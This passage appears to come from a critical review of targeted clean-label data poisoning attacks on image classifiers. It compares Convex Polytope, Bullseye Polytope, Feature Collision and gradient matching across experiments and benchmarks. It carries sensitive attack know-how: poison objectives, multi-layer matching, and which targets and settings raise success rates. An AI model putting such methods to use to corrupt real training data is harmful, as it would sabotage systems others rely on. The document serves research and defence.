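Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that success was similarly very uneven for a different attack, gradient matching, against networks trained from scratch. They tried to get each of 100 airplane pictures misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time, while 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of the repeats. These were white-box attacks with full knowledge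 of the victim's data and training, so the percentages themselves don't carry over to the polytope attacks.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which images are vulnerable without running any attack. Their simplest measure is how often many clean networks, trained from different random starts, classify the image correctly over all epochs. Attacks on images that the networks often got wrong succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images that the networks nearly always got right, the success rate fell as low as 47.28%, depending on the poison class. They conclude that researchers should judge an attack by the hardest targets instead of random ones. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. The easy targets matter more if the attacker can choose among many, and Xu and colleagues advise defenders to find and protect those images.

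All this fits Aghakhani and colleagues' diagnosis that Bullseye Polytope mostly fails when clean frogs lie close to the target. An ordinary network should also rarely misclassify a frog that has many other frogs around it in feature space. Zhu and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, a noisy frog picture that they describe as probably an outlier of the frog class. Both Feature Collision and Convex Polytope succeeded on that picture, but only Convex Polytope succeeded on a more typical frog.

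The diagnosis would also explain why extra poisons help, since they can outnumber the nearby frogs. It is plausible, but it comes from looking at failed attacks after the fact. One could test it directly by removing the nearest frogs from the fine-tuning set and checking whether attacks on the resistant targets then succeed, or by comparing each target's distance from the nearest clean frog with how often the attack on it succeeds.

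Nearby frogs can't be the whole story, however, because success also depends heavily on how well the substitute networks match the victim's.

### When the attacker lacks the victim's pre-training data

Zhu and colleagues also tested Convex Polytope when the substitutes and victims shared fewer training images. They trained 12 substitutes on the first 2,400 images of each class. Some victims shared half of their training images with the substitutes, some had trained on all 4,800 images per class, and some shared none.

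Even with no shared images, the poisons worked on some victims with an unfamiliar architecture. They transferred better to large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to smaller ones such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit more to their training data, but they also conclude that the attack may remain powerful without that data as long as the victim's network generalises well. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, since overfitting normally makes a network generalise worse, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size, overfitting and accuracy.

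Aghakhani and colleagues compared the two attacks under similar conditions. They trained the victim models on the first 2,400 images of each class. They trained the substitute models on either images 1,201 to 3,600, half of which were also in the victims' training data, or images 2,401 to 4,800, which had no overlap with it.

With half the images in common, the results resembled those of the standard experiment. Averaged over all iterations, Bullseye Polytope, BP-3x and BP-5x outperformed Convex Polytope by 5.82, 8.56 and 9.27 points, respectively. With no images in common, the success rates of both attacks dropped to 20–25%, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better than Convex Polytope.

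The victims' training data, the fine-tuning images and the targets are the same in both tests, and only the substitutes differ. The clean frogs around each target are therefore equally close in both tests, so they can't explain the drop. The poisons must be in worse positions in the victim's feature space.

The margin bound suggests an untested explanation for why centring stops helping. Centring can make the attack tolerate a larger gap between the target and the average of the poisons. If the substitutes and the victim learned from different images, the gap may grow so much that a modest gain in tolerance rarely changes the outcome. The attacks that still succeed would then mostly be on easy targets, where either method works.

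A success rate of 20–25% is still far above chance. A clean network misclassifies about 8% of images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would misclassify a frog as a ship less than 1% of the time. Victims trained on half as many images are probably less accurate, but not by enough to explain the attacks' success rate.

Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the test without overlap is stricter than the usual threat models, because the attacker has seen neither the victim's network nor any of its data except the poisons. The test still makes the attack easier in one way, because both halves of the data come from CIFAR-10 and share the same ten classes, small image size and collection method. An attacker who gathered images from the web would face a larger mismatch with the victim's data.

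### Targets photographed from several angles

The experiments so far assume that the victim will classify the exact image file that the attacker used. A camera at a gate or on a car never takes the same picture twice. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore extended Bullseye Polytope to work with several photographs of the same object. With $N$ photographs $x_t^{(1)},\dots,x_t^{(N)}$, the attack replaces the target's feature vector in each substitute network $i$ with the average

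$$\nu^{(i)}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi^{(i)}\big(x_t^{(n)}\big)$$

and then centres the poisons on $\nu^{(i)}$ as before. The number of poisons stays at five. The researchers reason that a good feature extractor puts photographs of the same object close together, so that a new photograph should also land near the average.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this might help. Suppose the photographs' feature vectors are independent draws around a common centre with total variance $s^2$. The expected squared distance between a new photograph and the average of $N$ others is

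$$s^2\left(1+\frac1N\right)$$

This is $2s^2$ with one photograph, $1.2s^2$ with five, and $1.1s^2$ with ten, so five photographs give most of the possible gain. These figures are only a rough guide because the views of a turning car aren't independent draws. The front and the side, for example, may form separate clusters.

Centring the poisons on the average doesn't guarantee that every view will be misclassified, even among the photographs the attacker used. For a linear classifier, the poison class's lead at the average point $\nu$ is the average of its leads at the individual photographs. If five views have leads of 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 over a rival class, the average is 0.6, so the average point is assigned to the poison class, but the two views with negative leads are not.

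To test the extension, Aghakhani and colleagues used a dataset with photographs of 20 cars, each rotated through a full circle in steps of 3 or 4 degrees. They shrank the photographs to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels and kept the 14 cars that the substitute networks recognised with more than 90% accuracy. The other six would have been easier to attack, which would have inflated the success rate. Using ships as the poison class would also have inflated it, because the networks already tended to mistake the cars for ships, so they chose frogs. The attacker's photographs were evenly spaced around the circle, so when there were five, they were 72 degrees apart.

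With a frozen extractor and five photographs of the target, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.56% of photographs from angles that the attacker had not used, 14 points more than Convex Polytope. With one photograph, its success rate was over 16 points lower, which implies a rate of about 33%. Even a single photograph was therefore enough for the attack to work from many other angles, presumably because the extractor was trained to ignore differences in angle.

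These percentages come from many photographs but only 14 cars. If the attack tended to succeed or fail on all views of a car together, the standard error would be about 13 points. The gain from one photograph to five is more reliable because it compares the same cars. The test varied only the viewing angle, and changes in lighting, distance or background could move a photograph further in feature space.

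The cars' source may make them easier targets than the frogs. They come from a different image collection than the automobiles in the victim's fine-tuning set, so they may have fewer close neighbours of their own class, and such neighbours seem to protect a target. The 90% accuracy requirement works against this by removing cars that the networks misclassified too often, but it doesn't account for distances in feature space.

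Using more photographs of each car helps less when the victim retrains the whole network. In that setting, using five photographs instead of one raised BP-3x's success rate on unseen angles by 12 points. With one photograph per car, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 51% of trials and Convex Polytope in 34%, but those rates are probably for the photograph that the attacker used, not for unseen angles. Success rates on unseen angles were lower, even with the extra photographs.

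## What happens when the victim fine-tunes the whole network?

Poisons that match the target only at the last layer almost never work on a victim that retrains its feature extractor along with the classifier. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by matching the target at several depths of the network. Convex Polytope then succeeded in more than 60% of trials on each architecture included among the substitute networks. In a later comparison, Bullseye Polytope performed much better than Convex Polytope. Neither attack works on GoogLeNet.

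### How fine-tuning breaks the polytope

Proposition 1 assumes that the feature vectors stay where they are, and fine-tuning moves them. Let φ′ be the extractor after fine-tuning, and let $d(x)=\phi'(x)-\phi(x)$ be the distance and direction in which it moves image $x$. If the weights $c_j$ left a residual $r$ before fine-tuning, the same weights afterwards leave

$$r' = r + d(x_t)-\sum_j c_j\,d\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)$$

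If fine-tuning moves every image by the same amount, the last two terms cancel and the movement does no harm to the attack. For example, suppose the poisons are at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and the target is inside their triangle at (1,1). Moving all four points 3 to the right keeps the target inside, but moving only the poisons leaves it outside, 3 away from the weighted average that used to match it.

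Fine-tuning tends toward the second case. The poisons are in the training set with the label "ship", so training lowers its loss by moving their features toward those of the other ships. The target isn't in the training set, so its features move with those of the poisons only to the extent that the network processes it like them. In the AlexNet experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the target's features didn't follow those of the poisons.

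Zhu and colleagues add that the poisons all come from one class, so a deep network can probably generalise well enough to tell them from the target. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that even a white-box attacker has this problem, because the attacker knows the extractor before fine-tuning but not what it will be like afterwards.

Both groups fine-tuned their victim networks with a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 when the feature extractor was frozen. Aghakhani and colleagues describe the resulting feature space as only "(slightly) different", but they report a success rate below 5% for last-layer Convex Polytope. Neither group reports how far the features moved.

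In the original experiment, last-layer poisons never fooled ResNet50, even though three of the substitutes were ResNet50s. They worked best on ResNet18, which was not among the substitutes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smaller networks generalise less well, which makes them less able to separate the target from the poisons, although with a frozen extractor they had found that networks that generalise better were more vulnerable. But a success rate below 5% means fewer than three frogs out of 50, so the ranking of the victim networks may depend on a few images.

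### Matching the target at several depths

Zhu and colleagues cut each substitute network into $n$ blocks by depth. In ResNet-like networks, they cut at the pooling layers, where the network reduces the resolution of its features. Let $\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}$ be the part of network $i$ that runs from the first block to the end of block $l$. The multi-layer attack minimises

$$\sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Big\|\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{l,j}^{(i)}\,\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)\Big\|^2}{\big\|\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_t)\big\|^2}$$

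over the poisons' pixels and the weights. The constraints are the same as before. For $l=n$, the inner sum is the original last-layer objective, apart from a factor of ½.

Each block of each network has its own set of weights. With 12 substitute networks and four blocks, for example, Convex Polytope has to find 48 sets of weights in each round instead of 12, which further slows an already slow attack. Aghakhani and colleagues apply Bullseye Polytope to several layers in the same way, but fix every weight at $1/k$.

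The poisons probably can't satisfy the condition in the early blocks, whose features are still close to the pixels. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the frog and a weighted average of 0.7 over the five ships. If no ship's pixel can change by more than 0.1, the average can't fall below 0.6. Deeper blocks respond to pixel changes in more complicated ways, which gives the optimiser more freedom. The multi-layer attack is therefore best seen as a compromise between depths that leaves some residual at each.

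### Why should several layers help?

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for making the poisons work at several depths. First, a linear classifier trained on features from an early block generalises worse than one trained on the final features. They infer that the target's features should be more likely to drift away from those of its own class during training, which must happen for the attack to succeed. Second, poisons that work at several depths have in effect fooled networks of several depths, so the ensemble is more varied and the poisons should transfer better.

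Their experiment shows that the multi-layer attack works much better than the last-layer one, but it doesn't test either reason. The first is also incomplete, because the victim classifies images with the whole network, including the later blocks that generalise well, not with a linear classifier on its early features. The second reason isn't specific to fine-tuning, so if it were the main one, extra layers should also help against frozen extractors. According to the paper's introduction, they do, but its experiments with frozen extractors match only the last layer.

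Zhu and colleagues say that suitable poisons "probably" exist, because different models trained on the same data can often be fooled by the same perturbations. They add that such perturbations will "hopefully" also keep the polytope near the target after training.

There is a simpler argument, which isn't in either paper. Let $h(x)$ be the output of a block for image $x$, and suppose the next layer computes $Wh(x)+b$. If $h(x_t)=\sum_j c_j h(x_p^{(j)})$, then

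$$Wh(x_t)+b=\sum_j c_j\Big(Wh\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)+b\Big)\qquad\text{for every } W \text{ and } b$$

However much fine-tuning changes that layer, its output for the target is still the same weighted average of its outputs for the poisons. In the last-layer attack, this holds only for the final classifier, but the multi-layer attack extends it to the first layer after each block.

The protection doesn't last long, because most layers are followed by a nonlinear step. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If two poisons have outputs of −1 and 3 and the target has their average, 1, this step changes the poisons' outputs to 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but leaves the target's at 1. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier blocks, and therefore $h$. Matching at several depths should still slow the polytope's decay, but it can't guarantee that the target stays inside.

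Equal weights may also help here. The earlier argument about the linear classifier's training steps extends to $W$. If the error signals that reach this layer from above are equal for all the poisons, a training step on Bullseye Polytope's poisons changes $W$ roughly as if the victim had trained on the frog with the label "ship". Convex Polytope's unequal weights don't have this property. This could be why Bullseye Polytope's lead is larger when the victim retrains the whole network, but nobody has tested this explanation, and real error signals differ from poison to poison.

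A more direct approach includes the victim's training in the computation. *MetaPoison* simulates two training steps each time it updates the poisons and adjusts the pixels so that the target's label changes after those steps. Against a network fine-tuned end to end, it reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images. Before fine-tuning, its poisons didn't overlap the target in feature space or even lie among the target's class, but fine-tuning still moved the target across the boundary. This setting was easier in one important respect, because the attacker knew the victim's initial parameters.

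### Success rates on CIFAR-10

In these experiments, the attacker used the smaller ensemble of 12 substitutes and the same ships, frogs and perturbation budget as before. In the original paper, multi-layer Convex Polytope succeeded in more than 60% of trials on each of the four grey-box victims.

That is higher than the roughly 50% that Convex Polytope achieved on most victims with a frozen extractor, but the difference doesn't show that retraining the extractor makes a victim easier to poison. The frozen-extractor attack matched only the last layer, and its substitutes came from six architectures instead of four, so a smaller share of them closely resembled each grey-box victim. A victim that can adjust all its parameters may also fit the poisons' labels more completely, which would help the attacker. Separating these effects would require running the multi-layer attack on frozen and retrained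 versions of the same victims, with the same substitutes.

Aghakhani and colleagues later compared the attacks on eight victims, after 1,500 iterations. The table gives Bullseye Polytope's lead over Convex Polytope in percentage points. The grey-box row is calculated from the other three.

| Victims | BP | BP-3x |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 18.25 | 26.75 |
| Black-box: MobileNetV2, ResNet18, DenseNet121 | about 18 | about 24 |
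| Black-box: GoogLeNet | about 0 | about 0 |
| Grey-box: SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29-2x64d, DPN92 | about 23 | about 35 |

An average lead of 18.25 points is 73 more successes in 400 trials, or about nine frogs out of 50. With a frozen extractor and a single dropout draw, the lead after 800 iterations was equivalent to fewer than three frogs. On every network except GoogLeNet, Bullseye Polytope led by 10 to 30 points and BP-3x by 10 to 50. All the victims were tested on the same 50 frogs, so the seven results aren't independent, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of frogs.

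Aghakhani and colleagues write that Bullseye Polytope's advantage over Convex Polytope is especially clear in the black-box setting. In percentage points, however, their overall averages are possible only if the advantage is larger on the grey-box victims. The statement could still be true in proportional terms if Convex Polytope had much lower success rates on the black-box victims.

As with a frozen extractor, the poisons hardly changed the victims' accuracy on other images.

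### The failure on GoogLeNet

None of the attacks transferred to GoogLeNet when the victim retrained it. Both groups attribute this to GoogLeNet's architecture differing more from the substitutes than the other victims' architectures do. This makes it harder to find changes to the poisons that keep the polytope around the target throughout training.

The architectures fit this explanation. GoogLeNet has no shortcut connections, which carry features past one or more layers. Instead, it passes its features through parallel branches with filters of different sizes and joins the results. All four substitute architectures have shortcut connections in some form, and so do the three black-box victims on which the attacks worked.

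But results from one network can't show which difference matters, or whether the architecture is the cause at all. GoogLeNet might generalise well enough to keep the frog apart from the poisons, which is how Zhu and colleagues explain the failure of the last-layer attack on larger networks. One test would be to add GoogLeNet to the substitutes, as both groups did for frozen extractors, and see whether the attack then works. Another would be to attack a different network without shortcuts, such as a VGG network.

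Whatever the cause, the failure limits what an attacker can learn from the black-box results. An average over MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 applies to victims that resemble the substitutes, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't know whether it is more like ResNet18 or GoogLeNet.

### Did stopping early favour Bullseye Polytope?

Aghakhani and colleagues stopped the end-to-end attacks after 1,500 iterations to save time, whereas Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 4,000. Bullseye Polytope converges faster, so stopping early may exaggerate its advantage over Convex Polytope.

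Convex Polytope may not have finished optimizing its poisons. If BP-3x led by about 35 points on the grey-box victims, Convex Polytope's average success rate there was at most about 65%, and that would require BP-3x never to fail. If BP-3x succeeded in 85% of trials, for example, Convex Polytope succeeded in only about 50%, well below what Zhu and colleagues had reported for the same four architectures.

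But the early stop probably doesn't explain all of Bullseye Polytope's lead. With a frozen extractor, BP-3x was about ten points ahead after 800 iterations, and BP-5x seems to have been about as far ahead after 4,000. If Convex Polytope only needed more time, the gap should have narrowed. The end-to-end attack may behave differently, and only a longer run could show whether it does. At the speed Aghakhani and colleagues measured, 4,000 iterations of Convex Polytope would take 52 hours per target, or about 109 days for all 50 on one graphics card.

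The comparison overstates Convex Polytope's value to an attacker with limited computing time, because it took at least 12 times as long as Bullseye Polytope to complete its 1,500 iterations. The early stop matters more when judging whether centring the target produces better poisons or only produces them sooner.

BP-3x uses extra dropout draws, while Convex Polytope uses only one. Aghakhani and colleagues say they found no benefit from multi-draw dropout for Convex Polytope, though they give no figures. If they are right, BP-3x's full lead of 26.75 points fairly reflects the difference between the two attacks at their best after 1,500 iterations.

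### An error in the public code

On 10 January 2020, Zhu, Huang and colleagues announced a correction on the page for their public code. Until then, the program had not passed the end-to-end setting to the function that computes the poisons. They asked anyone whose end-to-end attack had failed to try again.

Without that setting, the function presumably matched only the last layer, and that version of the attack almost never succeeds against a retrained network. So a failed replication with the earlier code isn't evidence against the multi-layer attack.

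The error probably didn't affect the published results. Zhu and colleagues report that on grey-box victims the last-layer attack almost never succeeded, while the multi-layer attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. That difference couldn't have appeared if both runs had matched only the last layer. Aghakhani and colleagues used the released code for their comparison and don't say which version. But their Convex Polytope attack succeeded in 34% of end-to-end trials on the car photographs, so it almost certainly used several layers.

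In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) independently tested both polytope attacks, but not against end-to-end fine-tuning. Their benchmark covers frozen feature extractors and training from scratch, and their reconstruction of the original Convex Polytope experiment retrains only the linear layer. They fine-tuned a whole network only to test another attack, Feature Collision, which succeeded in 92% of trials. That attack used 50 poisons computed on the victim's own pre-trained network. It had no fixed limit on how far a pixel could change, and it made at least one cat picture unrecognisable.

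## How much of the success survives independent testing?

In independent tests, Bullseye Polytope succeeds 85% of the time on one dataset and 100% on another when the attacker has the victim's exact feature extractor. When the attacker makes the poisons on a single substitute network and the victim uses a different one, both polytope attacks succeed in at most about 10% of trials. Some of these successes are mistakes the victim would have made without any poisons.

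These figures come from the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. It is fully independent only for Bullseye Polytope, because Tom Goldstein co-wrote both the benchmark and the papers that introduced Feature Collision and Convex Polytope. This is no reason to doubt the benchmark's poor results for Convex Polytope.

### Changing one part of the experiment at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first re-created the Convex Polytope experiment, then changed one part at a time. In their baseline, the attacker uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to make five poisons with a budget of 0.1, and the victim retrains the last layer of the same network on 500 images. Each trial used a random target, poison class and set of base images, and one of ten trained copies of the network. Convex Polytope succeeded in 88 of 100 trials.

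That is well above the roughly 50% in the original paper because this baseline is white-box, a setting that Zhu and colleagues didn't test. The baseline also differs in that the victim's fine-tuning images were among those used to train its extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe this overlap as a weakness of the original experiment, but Zhu and colleagues had used separate images from the same classes for the two steps.

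| Change to the baseline | CP success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 instead of 25.5/255 | 80% |
| Frog targets and ship poisons only | 83% |
| Extractor trained on CIFAR-100 | 100% |
| Target image mirrored after the attacker makes the poisons | 40% |
| Extractor trained with data augmentation and Adam | 37% |
| Extractor trained with data augmentation and SGD | 12% |
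| Victim uses a MobileNetV2 | 16% |

The standard errors are about 3 to 5 percentage points, so the smaller budget and the fixed pair of classes may have made no difference to Convex Polytope. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the smaller budget significantly weakened every attack, but Convex Polytope's drop is only about one and a half standard errors. In a separate experiment with about 50 trials, what appears to be the same Convex Polytope baseline scored 100%, which is another reason to give little weight to a ten-point difference. Feature Collision fell much further, from 92% to 7%, though its baseline had no fixed pixel limit.

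They adopted the budget of 8/255 because many supposedly clean poisons look visibly distorted. They call one example, a Convex Polytope poison made from an airplane picture at the original budget, "extremely noisy". The attack still succeeded in 80% of trials at the smaller budget, so most of that distortion was unnecessary, at least when the attacker knows the network.

The largest drops came from changes to how the extractor was trained. *Data augmentation* means training the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of its images. *SGD*, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual optimiser for image networks, but earlier tests of these attacks had used Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues say in their main text that augmentation reduced Convex Polytope's success rate to 19.09%, but their appendix gives 37% with Adam and 12% with SGD. A rate of 19.09% can't come from 100 trials, but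 it could be 21 successes in 110, perhaps from an earlier run. All three figures are at least 50 points below the baseline.

Augmentation may protect the victim by producing a better extractor. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%, and a network that separates frogs and ships more clearly should make it harder to move a ship's features to a frog's. But the result for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes, suggests that this protection has limits. The only ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 that Schwarzschild and colleagues list was trained with both SGD and augmentation. If they used it for this test, Convex Polytope succeeded every time despite both measures.

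The difference may be that the CIFAR-100 extractor never learned to separate the classes in the victim's task. In the original experiments, the victim fine-tuned on classes its extractor already knew, which seems to have made the attack harder rather than easier, at least in the white-box setting.

The evidence about the optimiser is weaker. With augmentation in both cases, switching from Adam to SGD lowered Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12% but raised Feature Collision's from 42% to 51%, so we can't conclude that SGD generally makes networks harder to poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues also list no ResNet-18 trained with Adam, so it is unclear which network produced the 37%.

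### The same percentage of poisons can have very different effects

Papers on poisoning usually report the attacker's share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% and enlarged the fine-tuning set. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% with five poisons among 500 images to 88% with 50 among 5,000 and 26% with 500 among 50,000. Feature Collision's success rate, measured in its own baseline setting, rose from 46% to 78%.

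The researchers don't explain the opposite trends, but the difference between the two attacks' objectives may be the reason. A larger set contains more clean images of the target's class, some of which will be close to the target. Feature Collision pulls every additional poison toward the target, so the number of poisons near it also grows. Convex Polytope stops once some weighted average of the poisons matches the target, and with hundreds of poisons it may need to move only a few. The rest would remain ordinary ship images and do little to outweigh the extra frog images.

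### The standard benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then designed a common test for all the attacks. The attacker gets one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The victim freezes a feature extractor also trained on CIFAR-100 and fits a linear classifier to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class. The attacker may alter 25 of these images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Each attack has 100 trials, and all the attacks use the same randomly chosen targets and base images.

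A second version uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The extractors learn the first 100 classes, and the victim's classifier learns the other 100. The 250 poisons make up only 0.5% of the fine-tuning set but half of the poison class.

Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the benchmark team's published CIFAR-10 poisons on three more networks, including a ResNet-18 with the same architecture as the attacker's but different parameters. These tests aren't independent, but anyone can repeat them with the same files. The table combines both sets of results, as percentages.

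| Dataset and victim's extractor | FC | CP | BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22 | 33 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, another ResNet-18 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TinyImageNet, the attacker's own VGG16 | 49 | 14 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet, average of ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 | 2 | 1 | 10.5 |

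Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 85% to 10% when the victim's ResNet-18 differs from the attacker's only in its parameters. Changing the architecture as well makes little difference. The poisons seem to fit one particular network, and even a network of the same design represents the images differently enough that the attack usually fails.

Some of the numbers published by Schwarzschild and colleagues are inconsistent. Their appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 success rates than the main text for Convex Polytope (24% white-box and 4.5% black-box) and Feature Collision (16% and 3.5%), but the same rates for Bullseye Polytope. Their results page lists Feature Collision at 32% on the black-box TinyImageNet test, but the paper's main text and appendix both give 2%, so the 32% is probably a typo.

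### How much of a 4–9% success rate is ordinary error?

A victim sometimes assigns the target to the poison class for reasons unrelated to the poisons, and the benchmark counts this as a success. Training the same victims on the same images without the poisons would show how often this happens, but neither Schwarzschild and colleagues nor Aghakhani and colleagues report such a baseline.

The estimate for the original experiments, which divided the victim's errors evenly among the nine wrong classes, also works here. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that classifiers trained on 2,500 clean images correctly labelled 80.4% of test images with the ResNet-18 extractor, 79.5% with MobileNetV2 and 75.0% with VGG11. The corresponding ordinary error rates are 2.2%, 2.3% and 2.8%. The estimate holds even if the victim's errors are concentrated in a few classes, because the poison class is chosen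 at random.

With only 100 targets, the true baseline could easily be a few points higher or lower. It may be higher, judging by the benchmark's results for the clean-label backdoor attack. That attack was designed for victims that train from scratch and isn't meant to place anything in the feature space of a frozen extractor. It still scored 4–7% on the five networks that the attacker hadn't seen, about the same as Feature Collision. Some of that may be due to the trigger, which covers part of the target image, so 4–7% is probably an upper estimate of ordinary error.

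Bullseye Polytope had an average success rate of 8% on those five networks. Ordinary errors would account for about a third of those successes if the ordinary error rate is 2.5%, and nearly two-thirds if it is 5%. Convex Polytope averaged 6%, so most of its successes on unseen networks could be ordinary errors.

Nearly all of Bullseye Polytope's 10.5% success rate on TinyImageNet must be due to the poisons. Even if the victim got 40% of its images wrong, it would put a random target in one particular wrong class only 0.4% of the time.

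### Why are these rates so much lower than in the original papers?

In the original experiments with frozen extractors, both attacks succeeded in a little under half of trials on unseen networks. The benchmark changed many things at once:

| | Original experiments | CIFAR-10 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute networks | 18 | 1 |
| Perturbation budget | 25.5/255 | 8/255 |
| Data used to train the extractors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
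| Poisons | 5 of 500 images | 25 of 2,500 images |
| Clean images of the target's class | 50 | 250 |
| Victim's fine-tuning | Adam | SGD with augmentation |
| Classes | Frog to ship | Random |

No published test separates all these causes, but several results give evidence about one or two of them. The number of substitutes probably matters most. In the experiments that changed one factor at a time, Convex Polytope poisons made using a single ResNet-18 succeeded in only 16% of trials on MobileNetV2, even with the full original budget and both networks trained on CIFAR-10. The original attack used 18 substitutes, including three MobileNetV2s, and did much better on most victims.

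Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared one substitute with several inside the benchmark itself, using more poisons but the same 2,500 fine-tuning images. These are the success rates on black-box victims:

| Number of poisons | FC, one substitute | FC, several | CP, one substitute | CP, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

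This comparison comes closest to isolating a single cause, and the effect is large, but Schwarzschild and colleagues don't name the substitute networks. With several substitutes and 50 poisons, Convex Polytope succeeded 22% of the time on both the "black-box" victims and the network the attacker knew. That would be surprising if the victims' architectures were new to the attacker, so the substitutes may have included them. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't run this comparison for Bullseye Polytope.

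The same table also weakens the original case for Convex Polytope. Zhu and colleagues had found that it transferred much better than Feature Collision, but here Feature Collision is about equal with 50 poisons and far ahead with 250. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that the original comparison was uneven because Convex Polytope had a hard pixel limit, while Feature Collision had only a penalty for larger changes. With 250 poisons, the attacker alters every image in the poison class, which is unusual. Still, although a convex hull can tolerate larger errors in theory, this doesn't seem to help when the attacker can instead put hundreds of poisons right beside the target.

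The smaller budget accounts for less of the difference. In the earlier tests with 18 substitutes, reducing the budget to 0.03 (about 8/255) lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 42.5% to 33%. The switch to CIFAR-100 probably isn't the cause. The attacker's network and the victim's extractors were trained on the same CIFAR-100 images, so this wasn't the harder test in which the attacker lacks the victim's pre-training data.

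The victim's fine-tuning procedure seems to affect success, at least for Convex Polytope. With five poisons among 500 images and an extractor trained on CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded in 100% of white-box trials in the one-change-at-a-time experiments but in 19% under the benchmark's settings. The main known differences are the benchmark's smaller perturbation budget and its fine-tuning procedure. The procedure is the more likely cause, since the smaller budget lowered success by only 8 points elsewhere. The benchmark's victim uses a lower learning rate and trains on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the poisons. The attacker placed the original poisons around the target in feature space, and cropping and mirroring move the copies away from those positions.

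This also qualifies an earlier argument about why Bullseye Polytope beats Convex Polytope by 85% to 33% in the white-box test. The victim uses the attacker's own extractor, so the target's features stay fixed, but augmentation still shifts the poisons' features. Centring the target may therefore help by protecting against small shifts after all, in addition to any gain from the poisons' higher average score.

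The benchmark is a fair way to compare attacks, but it underestimates what a determined attacker could do. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the number of networks small so that researchers with modest computers could run the test, but an attacker who cares about one target can train more substitute networks.

The limit on the number of poisons is looser. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 images, depending on the class, and 8 on average. An attacker would therefore usually need to control more than one source to alter 25 of the 250 images in a class, or 10%. The original experiments also let the attacker alter 10% of the poison class.

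### Victims that train from scratch

The benchmark tests both polytope attacks on victims that train from scratch, although neither attack was designed for such victims. It also tests *gradient matching* on them, an attack that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2020 as Witches' Brew. Gradient matching alters the poisons so that training on them changes the network's parameters in much the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

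| Attack | CIFAR-10, 500 poisons | TinyImageNet, 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 1.33% | 4% |
| CP | 0.67% | 0% |
| BP | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 26% | 32% |

The CIFAR-10 column is an average over three architectures. Gradient matching did best on ResNet-18 (45%) and worst on VGG11 (8%). By the estimate used above, ordinary error alone should produce a success rate of around 0.6% for a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10, so Convex Polytope's 0.67% is no evidence that it works. Bullseye Polytope's 2.33% is only seven successes in 300 trials.

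In Schwarzschild and colleagues' TinyImageNet tests, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and gradient matching in 8. Aghakhani and colleagues emphasise this 12-point lead, but with so few trials it could easily be chance. It is more surprising that Bullseye Polytope works there at all. Its 44% success rate is far higher than ordinary classification error could produce with 200 classes.

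Aghakhani and colleagues point to TinyImageNet's larger images, which give the attacker more pixels to change. The poisons also make up half of their class on TinyImageNet but only a tenth on CIFAR-10. That difference in share can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues later ran Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet with a budget of 0.05%, about 50 poisons or a tenth of a class, and it still succeeded in 34% to 75% of runs, depending on the targets.

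The victim's low accuracy may be part of the reason. A VGG16 trained on TinyImageNet labels only 59% of test images correctly, so there must be many targets that are already close to a class boundary. Such targets are rare on CIFAR-10, where networks are far more accurate.

### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues' work on gradient matching showed how much targets differ. They define four measures of a target's difficulty in the September 2026 revision of their paper.

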